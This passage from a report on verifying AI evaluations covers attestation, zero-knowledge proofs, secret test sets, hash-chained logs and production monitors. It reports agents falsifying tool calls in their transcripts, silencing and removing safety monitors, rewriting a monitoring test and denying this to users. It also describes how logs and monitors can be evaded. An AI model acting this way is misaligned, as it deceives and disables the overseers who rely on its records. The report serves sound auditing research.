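Deeper access can expose behaviour that carefully chosen answers conceal. Tlaie and Farrell distinguish four levels. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. De facto white-box access lets an evaluator run any analysis without copying the weights. White-box access gives the evaluator complete access to the model. At the deeper levels, an evaluator can look for hidden triggers or check whether the output is sensitive to a person's race. An auditor who could read Slack and colleagues' program would see both rules.

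However, deeper access requires the developer's cooperation, so the developer knows about the test. The evaluator must also confirm that the inspected model is the one serving customers, either by comparing its replies with those ordinary accounts receive or through technical proof such as a secure enclave's signed statement. For a high-stakes audit, the best combination is probably deep inspection followed by checks through ordinary accounts.

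None of these remedies helps if the test itself is too lenient. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) lists six ways to undermine a platform safety audit, including negotiating over the audit's rules and lobbying over its pass mark. It recommends tying the pass mark to a published target.

### Many private submissions, one published score

A developer can also mislead without falsifying any answers. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Trask and colleagues cite *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which found that one frontier developer tested 27 private model variants there and then published the top scorer.

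The best of 27 scores is probably partly luck. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points above the true value on average, because the largest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about two standard deviations above the mean. A developer that submitted only one variant would not get this advantage.

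Real variants also differ in quality, and trying several before choosing one is a normal part of product development. If the leaderboard allows private testing, a developer breaks no rule by using it. The operator can remove the part of the score due to luck by discarding the votes used to choose the variant and collecting new ones for it. New votes will not correct the score of a variant that the developer tuned to please voters at the expense of accuracy or safety. Publishing the number of private variants would at least let readers see how much selection took place.

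The 27 variants are evidence of selective reporting but don't prove deception, since every score could be genuine. Proving deception would require evidence such as records showing that a developer knowingly gave evaluators different answers from those its customers received, or advertised one model's score as another's. A leaderboard can make the second kind of deception easier to detect by storing a hash of the variant it tested, or that variant's replies to a fixed set of prompts, and comparing these with the released model's.

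## Secret tests and proof of what was run

A developer can prepare for a test, or handle it differently from ordinary use, only if it can recognize the questions, so evaluators want to keep them secret. Developers want to keep their models' weights secret, because a copy would give away an expensive model and perhaps dangerous capabilities. The public sees neither, so it needs other evidence that the evaluator ran the stated test on the stated model.

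The conflict disappears if the weights are public, because evaluators can download the model and test it on their own computers. A proprietary model usually runs on the developer's machines, which receive the questions in plain text. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. The questions can also leak by accident. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on benchmark data, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that this contamination raises scores more in larger models.

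### Reserve sets, marker strings and contracts

A reserve set consists of prompts that the evaluator has never sent to any model, so the first model tested on them cannot have trained on them. But once the evaluator sends the prompts through an ordinary API, the developer has a copy, so each test uses up part of the reserve. MLCommons, the industry group behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, keeps a reserve set. Its suppliers wrote the prompts under nondisclosure agreements, and few members of the benchmark's working groups saw them.

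A marker string is a long random code that benchmark authors put in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the code, it was probably trained on the test files. The method depends on developers running the search, and it fails when somebody copies the questions to a website without the code.

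Contracts can forbid a developer from logging the test questions or training on them. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that such agreements have long kept outside tests confidential, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to prevent even accidental leaks. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, but consider this unfeasible for now. Working on-site protects the model's weights better than it protects the questions, because the questions are still processed on the developer's machines.

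### NIST's test server for TrojAI

Another approach is to give both secrets to a third party. NIST did something close to this for TrojAI, a research programme on hidden backdoors in AI models. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded the programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the test server. Research teams wrote programs to detect backdoors, and NIST built 19,264 models to test them on, about half of them with a backdoor. In each round, the teams received some of the models for training, and NIST kept the test models on its own machines.

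Each team packed its detector into a container and uploaded it to a shared folder. The server checked for new submissions about every ten minutes, because security policy barred it from accepting incoming connections. It copied the container into a virtual machine, ran it on the hidden models with the network switched off, and copied the results out. Teams could first try their container on a few public models, since research code often fails when its author isn't there to fix it.

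NIST chose not to send the test models to the teams because it wanted to measure automatic detection, and researchers could have inspected the models by hand. They might also have learned how the hidden backdoors worked. A test server must also control what it sends back. NIST's server returned logs and plots to each team, and a program that can write freely to its own log could use it to leak hidden data. Limiting the number of submissions helps too, because a team can learn about a hidden test from repeated scores.

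In TrojAI, the teams handed over only a detector. A frontier developer would have to give the server's operator a copy of its model's weights, and the operator could read both the weights and the questions. The public would also have to trust the operator to report the result accurately.

### Fixing a test before revealing it

If the evaluator keeps the questions secret, it could change them after seeing the answers. A hash commitment prevents this. The evaluator takes the test set T, picks a long random value r, and publishes

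c = H(T, r),

where H is a cryptographic hash function. After the test, the evaluator publishes T and r, and anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with c. A mismatch would show that the evaluator had changed the test.

The random value prevents outsiders from guessing the secret. Suppose the evaluator commits to the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions without a random value. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible answer keys, and a laptop can hash them all within seconds. Adding a random value of 256 bits (256 zeros and ones) creates far too many combinations to try.

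The evaluator can also reveal part of the test and keep the rest secret. It first hashes each question with its own random value. It then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash is left to publish. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and for a test of 1,000 questions it has ten levels (2¹⁰ = 1,024). To reveal one question, the evaluator publishes the question, its random value and ten other hashes. These are enough to check that the question belonged to the original test.

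A developer can commit to its weights in the same way. If it does so before seeing any questions, it cannot retrain the model to answer them without changing the hash.

A commitment does not show that anybody ran the test. An evaluator could also commit to five tests and reveal only the one with the most convenient result. Publishing all commitments in a dated public log would let readers ask about the other four.

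### How attestation works

An evaluator can show that somebody ran the test by using a secure enclave, a hardware-protected environment designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading its memory. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The manufacturer also builds a unique secret into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from this secret, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets others verify the chip's signatures.

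Attestation is how the enclave shows outsiders what software it is running. It starts with measurement, which means hashing the software as it loads. The firmware hashes the operating system before handing control to it, the operating system hashes the next layer, and so on up to the evaluation program.

Outsiders can't tell from a hash alone which program it stands for. Reproducible builds let anyone read the source, build the program and calculate the expected hash, as they do for published packages.

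The chip then signs a report that contains the measurements, a random number chosen by the person checking the report, and a public key that the enclave created when it started. The random number shows that the report is new. Only this enclave can decrypt data encrypted with the public key.

The evaluator and the developer each check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, look for their random number, and compare the measurements with the hashes they expected, so neither has to rely on the other's check. They send in the questions and the weights only if everything matches.

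Outsiders still have to trust the manufacturer, because they cannot rebuild the processor's lowest layers of software, which are closed source. The attested software can also be unsafe. If it allows remote logins, an administrator could log in after the chip has signed the report and change the program. The software inside an enclave therefore has to block logins, and it also has to restrict outgoing messages.

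Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with tests of hacking ability, because if a model changed its harness, the hashes would no longer match and the machine would halt. This seems too optimistic, because by their own description each layer is hashed as it loads, so an agent that took over a running harness would not change the earlier hashes. Testers who use an enclave still need to separate the agent from the grader.

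### The Double Blind Evals pilot

Attestation protects two parties from each other only if both know what the software will do with their data. In an evaluation, however, the code may be secret, since both the developer's program for running the model and the evaluator's grading method can contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. The system checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, such as the mathematical operations of a public machine-learning library. None of these functions can send data over a network, so the hidden code should not be able to leak the other side's secrets.

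In the proposed procedure, either the developer or the evaluator can rent the enclave, but the renter gains no special power except to switch the machine off. The developer may provide a mock version of the model so the evaluator can write and debug its code. Both parties then check the attestation, upload their encrypted material and review each other's code. The enclave runs the code only when both have approved it.

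In a 2026 trial of this method, Google supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model. The questions came from AILuminate's reserve set and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's replies, which its staff then judged. The test ran on one Google Cloud virtual machine with an Intel processor, whose TDX feature encrypts memory, and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip in its protected mode. PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the uploads and approvals. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with private prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context.

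An earlier trial in 2024, with the UK institute and Anthropic, used the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a dataset. The new pilot was an advance because both sides had something valuable to protect. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing an NVIDIA article, and found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. They report no scores, so the pilot shows that such a test can be run but adds nothing to what the public knows about the model's safety.

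The pilot also fell short of the design in three ways. First, Gemini's software used proprietary functions that the team could not replace with public ones in the time available, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Second, the enclave's operating system has public source code, but outsiders cannot reproduce its builds because each requires private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

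These gaps compound each other. The general argument for enclaves depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user. Here Google was the cloud provider, and it also owned the model under test, supplied code that no outsider could fully read, and helped to verify the result. Many of the paper's authors also work there. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, and the set-up makes an accidental leak into training data much less likely than an ordinary API would. But an evaluator that distrusts Google would have little independent protection. Running the same test on another company's cloud, with builds that outsiders can reproduce, would be more convincing.

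### Attestable Audits and later replies

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier prototype that also covers the model's use after the test. During the audit, the enclave signs a record containing the score and hashes of the model, audit code and dataset, then publishes it in a public log. When the developer later offers the model to users, a new enclave reads the record and refuses to load any model with a different hash. It then signs each reply along with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result, so users can check that the reply came from the audited model.

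| | Attestable Audits | Double Blind Evals |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Processor-only enclave on Amazon's cloud | Intel processor and NVIDIA H100 on Google's cloud |
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Test | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Private prompts from AILuminate and Singapore |
| Cost | About 48 times the GPU price per token | Less than 5% extra computing |
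| Checks later replies | Yes | No |
| Companies to trust | Amazon | Google, Intel and NVIDIA |

The large difference in cost arises mainly because Amazon's enclaves had no GPU, so the model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Schnabl and colleagues' summary gives a cost overhead of 21.7 times, but their price table shows that this figure is for a processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the price roughly doubled to $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the GPU. They expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times.

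They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original on the GPU. Their system can produce a signed statement that the compressed model came from the original, and they propose using it to justify auditing the compressed model and deploying the original. But the statement doesn't show that the two behave alike, and the gap of 7.5 percentage points suggests that they don't. Auditing the version that customers will use would avoid this problem.

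The parties could avoid relying on one company by repeating an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. Readers could then choose which manufacturer's signature to trust. However, every enclave would hold the weights and questions, so a weakness in any one could expose both.

Some ordinary AI services also use enclaves. Bicakci mentions a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an Intel enclave and publishes which versions of the model, software and standing instructions it has approved. If more developers serve their models this way, it will become easier to link an audit to later replies.

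### Physical attacks on enclaves

An enclave's guarantees depend on the chip's secrets staying hidden. Schnabl and colleagues cite several kinds of attack that have broken such protections, including side channels and memory aliasing. A side-channel attack infers a secret from effects such as timing. In memory aliasing, someone with access to the machine tampers with a memory module so that two addresses refer to the same location, and using one of them may bypass the enclave's protection. AMD released firmware updates in response to one such attack on its processors.

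Firmware cannot fix every physical attack. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which a device costing less than $1,000 sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The researchers recovered secret keys from machines with Intel's and AMD's current protections, including a key that let them forge Intel's attestation reports. They also used forged reports to undermine the protected mode of NVIDIA's graphics chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent this type of physical attack.

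That reply is reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly fears a remote hacker or another customer. It is less reassuring for an evaluator, because the machine's operator has the necessary access and may be the company under test. The Gemini pilot ran in Google's own data centres and used the Intel technology that TEE.fail affected. An evaluator can reduce this risk by renting the machine from a company with no stake in the result and by having someone inspect or guard the hardware. It should also reject reports from machines with outdated firmware or from chips whose keys are known to have leaked.

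### Proving a score without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics, can remove the need to trust the chip. It lets somebody prove a statement that depends on a secret without revealing the secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to test scores using zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check without exchanging messages with their creator.

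The developer first publishes h = H(W), the hash of its weights W. For a test with N questions xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, it then proves the following statement:

The developer knows weights W such that H(W) = h and (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ, W)| = s.

Here f(xᵢ, W) is the model's answer to question i, and s is the published score. If the answers are coded as 0 for no and 1 for yes, s is the error rate. A model that gets 80 of 1,000 questions wrong has s = 0.08.

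To create the proof, the developer first converts the model into a circuit, a long list of simple equations that hold only if every step of the calculation is right. The developer then runs the test normally and saves the inputs and outputs. Afterwards, a separate program uses the circuit, the weights and the saved data to prove that each output was calculated correctly, and the developer combines the proofs. This doesn't delay the model's replies because the proving happens after the test.

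The developer can publish the proofs for all the answers or add another proof that reveals only the total score. Publishing all the proofs lets outsiders look for problems that an average conceals, such as a face recognition system that works much better on white men. Revealing only the total score prevents competitors from using the outputs to train a copy, but it also prevents this kind of scrutiny.

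Zero-knowledge proofs solve only half of the conflict between evaluator and developer, because the developer has to run the model on the questions to produce the proof and therefore sees them. Commitments can still make the test fair. The developer publishes a hash of its weights and the evaluator publishes a hash of its questions before revealing them. The developer can't switch to a different model after seeing the questions, but the evaluator has to write new ones for the next test.

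The proof also has to cover the grading. This adds little work when grading only means comparing two numbers. If a judge model decides whether a reply is harmful, the developer must either prove the judge's calculation as well or publish the replies so that others can grade them.

### What proofs cost

South and colleagues demonstrated their method on small models, such as image classifiers and a replica of GPT-2. Proofs have since become practical for much larger models. The table compares three systems.

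| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Compared with ordinary inference | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 1,024 | 34 seconds | 341 times | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 93 seconds | 41–50 times | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 | About 9 seconds | 72–94 times | Yes |

The zkLLM figures come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a much longer time for zkLLM on Llama 2 7B, 388 seconds, so the set-up matters. The baselines for ordinary inference also differ. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) compared proving against his own software for running the same integer version of the model, while FlashProve's developers compared it against vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

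Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). This speed depends partly on the model's design, since Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. The developer needs about 39 minutes to prepare a commitment to the weights, which then covers roughly 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

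At that speed, a test with 1,000 prompts of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours to prove on one H100 (1,000 × 1,024 / 110 ≈ 9,300 seconds). The proofs would total about 19 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take 4.7 hours. With Sable, 1,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each would take about 26 hours on one graphics chip and cost $64, at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per request. These are small sums for a company that releases frontier models, because a test has a limited number of prompts. Proving every reply to every customer would multiply the cost of the whole service.

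Length is a bigger obstacle. FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens at a time, and Solberg tested Sable with up to 16,384. An agent that works for hours can produce far more text than that, and its results depend on tools and websites that neither system covers. For now, proofs suit question-and-answer tests much better than the agent tests that dominate assessments of dangerous capabilities.

Sable does not hide a model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs, or only 20 tests of 1,000 prompts each, would completely reveal a closed model. He therefore recommends the current version for open-weight models, where an auditor may still want to check whether a company is running the model it advertises.

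### Integer versions and partial checks

Language models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which computers round as they go, so the result can depend on the chip, the software and the number of other requests in the batch. A proof needs a calculation with only one correct result, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

The integer version can behave differently from the one customers use. In Solberg's tests, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely next token as the ordinary version 86.3% of the time. For FlashProve, he reports disagreement at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Small differences add up over a long reply. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's developers checked 192 replies from the ordinary version of Maverick, and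 none matched the integer version's first choice at every position. A developer that proves a score with the integer version but serves the ordinary floating-point version has therefore proved the score of a closely related model, not of its product. Serving the integer version would solve this but reduce accuracy somewhat.

Proofs also differ in how much of a reply they check. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, notes that a standard FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's most likely next token. This is enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but it accepts some tokens that are not the model's first choice, and it accepts replies that someone has cut short. In a safety test, a developer could therefore remove the harmful end of a reply and still have a valid proof. Sable checks every token and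 whether the reply followed the rule for when to stop.

Other researchers reduce the work by checking only a random sample of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run of this kind on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) combines sampling with checks that allow for normal rounding errors, so the developer can prove that replies came from the floating-point model it actually serves. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong, k random checks find an error with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. Twenty checks are therefore almost certain to find an error if half the calculation is wrong, but have only an 18% chance if 1% is wrong.

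Sampling is therefore good at catching a developer that saves money by running a much cheaper model, but weaker against somebody who wants to change a test result. Song acknowledges that, with the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Far fewer changes could turn a harmful answer into a refusal. An evaluator would therefore need much stricter settings, and reducing the tolerated share from 50% to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's measured proofs so far are also for small models. For example, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

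Enclaves are currently more practical for secret tests of large proprietary models because they hide both the questions and the weights and add little computing time. Proofs are better when the questions can become public and readers do not trust the hardware or its operator. An evaluator could also generate the proof inside an enclave, so that breaking the chip's security might expose the secrets but could not produce a false score.

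### Valid tests and the model people use

Both methods can show that a particular program calculated a particular score, but not that the score is meaningful. Some of the graders described earlier accept any file that contains the right number somewhere, and an enclave would still sign their results. Bicakci makes the same point about grant applications, where attestation can confirm which model and scoring rules an agency used but not whether its decision was fair. People still have to examine the questions and the grading, which is harder when the test is secret. An evaluator can let a few independent experts read all the questions, or use a Merkle tree to publish a random sample.

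A developer could also test many versions privately and publish only the proof for the best one, much like the private testing on Chatbot Arena. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to make the developer register each version before testing it and report every result.

The score also applies only to the weights that the developer committed to, and the developer can switch to different weights the next day. South and colleagues suggest letting users challenge individual replies, which the developer must then prove came from the tested model. If the developer uses a cheaper model for 5% of replies, 50 random challenges have a 92% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If it switches models for only one reply in 1,000, the same number of challenges has a 5% chance. A signature or proof for every reply, as in Attestable Audits, would reveal any switch, but only to customers who receive and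 check them.

A hash of a model's weights doesn't cover its standing instructions, filters or tools, which also affect its replies. A developer could therefore pass a safety test with cautious instructions, remove them before release, and still prove truthfully that it serves the weights it tested. Song's design guards against this by including hidden instructions in the commitment, and an enclave can measure them along with the other software.

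## Records and monitors, from the test run to live use

A valid proof of a score does not show how the agent earned it, so a reader also needs a record of the run. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and testers need transcripts to find cheating. A false transcript can make a false score look sound and can later mislead anyone who investigates an incident.

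### Who writes the transcript

The entries in a transcript come from different sources. The harness receives the model's requests directly, outside the sandbox. But it usually gets a command's result from the sandbox itself, where the agent may be able to falsify it, as in SWE-bench. The agent can't falsify a network gateway's list of connections or a model provider's log of requests this way unless it can reach the machine that stores the record. BenchShield relies on outside evidence of this kind to decide whether an agent cheated.

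Harnesses also leave things out of their records when nobody is tampering. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the records of five harnesses with a ledger that the sandbox kept separately. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. It dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the transcripts still looked complete. Of the 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

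Careful reading is a poor way to find such faults. The researchers made one change in each of 115 records, such as turning a failed test into a passed one. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. If 70 of 1,000 records were altered, a reader with Claude's rates would flag about 34 of them and about 47 unaltered ones, so most of the flags would be wrong.

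An automatic comparison with the ledger did much better. Using rules fixed before the runs, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The researchers made these alterations themselves, so real tampering might be harder to find. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check this way.

An agent's own summary is even weaker evidence than its transcript. During long tasks, agents write summaries so they can continue when the conversation no longer fits in the model's working memory. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that, during training, many instances of GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to these summaries to hide mistakes from the user. Some of the instructions were to invent missing historical data without disclosing it. Testers therefore need to keep the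 original messages as well.

### Falsified transcripts in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face produced the best-documented case of agents falsifying their transcripts. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' unedited reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of them (about 7%). In these, the transcript showed a command that the agent had not run.

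The agents were trying to fool ExploitGym's scorer, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the intended vulnerability. But they expected a judge model to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge, so the flags alone would have passed. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%.

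The falsification worked because some agents had taken over part of the system that ran their commands, and the transcript recorded whatever that system returned. These agents' preparations were still visible in the transcripts, and they made little effort to falsify their reasoning, where they often discussed the plan openly.

Wijk and colleagues found the 96 cases by having GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts. The search missed some, including falsified calls by the agent that started the main message board, so 96 is a minimum. Every case they saw was a small and obvious test, such as a command that appeared to print a word it could not have printed. They found no agent that had used the method to fake a whole solution. More careful falsification could have escaped them. They argue that they would then have expected to see some cases of intermediate skill, which is reasonable but depends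 on a search with known gaps.

The 7% is also not a general rate of falsification. OpenAI's experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents, and it picked these transcripts because they contained traces of the message board or the intrusion.

Some agents also aimed to remove old entries. They could edit log files inside their own containers, but OpenAI's transcripts did not depend on those files. The investigators found no successful edits after the fact but could not rule them out, because agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems after July 13, when the period under investigation ended.

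Most of the transcripts lacked small pieces of activity, partly because containers had reset during the runs. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that posted them. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could make this estimate only because the board was a second record of the same events.

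The investigators had too much text to analyze themselves, so they left much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators noticed no deception by their analysis agents but were not confident they would have detected it.

### A hash-chained log with three entries

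Testers can make later changes to a log visible by linking its entries with hashes. Each new hash covers the latest event and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), event i).

H is a cryptographic hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and the harness records three events.

| Entry | Event | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent runs the tests, and two fail | h(1) = H(h(0), event 1) |
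| 2 | The agent changes a test file | h(2) = H(h(1), event 2) |
| 3 | The agent runs the tests, and all pass | h(3) = H(h(2), event 3) |

Later, an attacker tries to hide the cheating by changing event 2 to "The agent changes the program". An auditor who recalculates H(h(1), event 2) gets a different value from the stored h(2). If the attacker replaces h(2) as well, hashing the new value with event 3 no longer gives the stored h(3).

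The attacker can also recalculate h(3), because anyone can use the hash function. The whole log is then consistent again, and only someone who kept a copy of the original h(3) can expose the change.

A secret key makes this kind of rewriting harder, because only someone with the key can calculate valid hashes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to tamper with a keyed log of ten entries, 100 for each of five methods, including editing an entry, deleting the middle one and swapping the first two. The check detected all of them. But the program that writes the log needs the key, so an attacker who controls that program can still produce a false log that passes the check.

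The chain also doesn't show whether a record was true when the harness made it. Suppose the third test run never took place, and the agent made the sandbox report that all tests had passed. The harness calculates h(3) from the false report in the usual way, and every hash is correct. Dai and colleagues made the coding harness aider leave out a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and its hash chain passed the check in all 28.

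An attacker can also cut off the end of the log. If they delete the last of three entries, the first two still have correct hashes, and nothing in the shortened log shows that a third existed. A secret key doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't need to calculate any new hashes. The tests of the keyed log did not include this attack.

To fix this, the harness can send the latest hash to an outside party during the run. If that party holds h(3), a log that ends with h(2) is clearly too short. An attacker could still remove entries made after the last of these checkpoints unnoticed. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, that could be up to ten minutes of activity, so the harness should also send one when the run ends.

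The outside party has to be independent of the organization that runs the agent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that even a log that only accepts new entries requires trust in the operator if it is kept on the operator's own systems. A timestamping service or a public log can hold the checkpoints instead.

### Events that never reached the log

A checkpoint protects only recorded events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a hash-chained log for agents with checkpoints on a blockchain, but explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

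*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record reveals the gap, but the auditor needs further evidence to explain it, such as which program connected to the gateway.

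Zhao also proves that an auditor cannot confirm the company's claim from the agent's log alone. In one case, the agent sends two approved emails. In another, it also sends an unapproved one and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so an auditor applying any rule to them must reach the same verdict in both cases, and "confirmed" would be wrong in the second. The auditor can disprove the claim by finding a single unapproved email, provided the record of approvals is complete. To confirm it, the auditor needs an independent record that would show any violation.

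By the same reasoning, a tester cannot use the transcript to show that an agent never contacted an outside website, but could use the log of a gateway that all traffic must pass through.

Regulation does not yet specify which records an auditor needs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao points out that the article does not identify which records would prove or disprove a particular claim.

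### Monitors in live use

After release, developers use similar records to watch for new problems. Four common tools can each stop working without producing an obvious error.

| Tool | What it does | How it can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Drift detector | Compares recent inputs or outputs with a reference sample | A changed setting makes it use last week's data as the reference, so a gradual change looks normal |
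| Safety classifier | Scores requests or replies for harm and blocks those above a threshold | Somebody raises the threshold |
| Activity monitor | Looks for suspicious actions in agents' transcripts | A new service doesn't send its transcripts |
| Repeated tests | Run the same tests on the live system at intervals | The test program crashes, and the dashboard still displays the last pass |

Several of these failures make the system look safer. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 harmful replies a day, and the classifier scores 90 of them above 0.8 and 40 above 0.95. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the number of blocked replies from 90 to 40, and a manager who watches only that number may conclude that the chatbot has improved. Missing transcripts have the same effect on an activity monitor. Developers should therefore also compare the number of transcripts received with the number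 of agents running, and treat a gap as a fault.

In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that its monitoring flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well have misbehaved about half as often, but the monitor may have caught a smaller share of its misbehaviour. People would have to read some unflagged runs from both models to tell which happened.

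Repeated tests catch only the problems that somebody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not covered. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. Monitoring a whole run can expose a plan whose individual steps look harmless.

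An absence of alerts is weak evidence of good behaviour. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's monitoring missed a two-month campaign by agents on a public website. OpenAI's automated tools did raise a useful alert on June 27, so the article goes too far in saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had discovered their agents' breakouts only through manual audits and outside researchers. Still, Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,006 past evaluation runs, which suggests that developers should keep old transcripts and search them again when they learn of a new problem.

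### OpenAI's agents and their monitors

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents, while doing ordinary internal coding work, had weakened the monitoring that checks whether agents act against human intentions. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, no outside website or service was hacked.

On October 3, an employee asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to create evaluation tasks from feedback in the workplace chat program Slack, and told it not to post anything there. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the agent first decided that this rule did not apply to safety alerts. It then reversed that decision and had a second agent silence the alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received an alert. The agent told the employee only that it had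 sent no messages.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates the second case to October 6. It involved an agent based on GPT-6 Astra that was assigned to copy part of a program from a reference version. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, but it passed on a weaker instruction when it delegated the work. The agents then removed the monitor and replaced the test that ensured monitoring was on with one that required monitoring to be absent. When the user asked, the first agent denied having removed the monitor.

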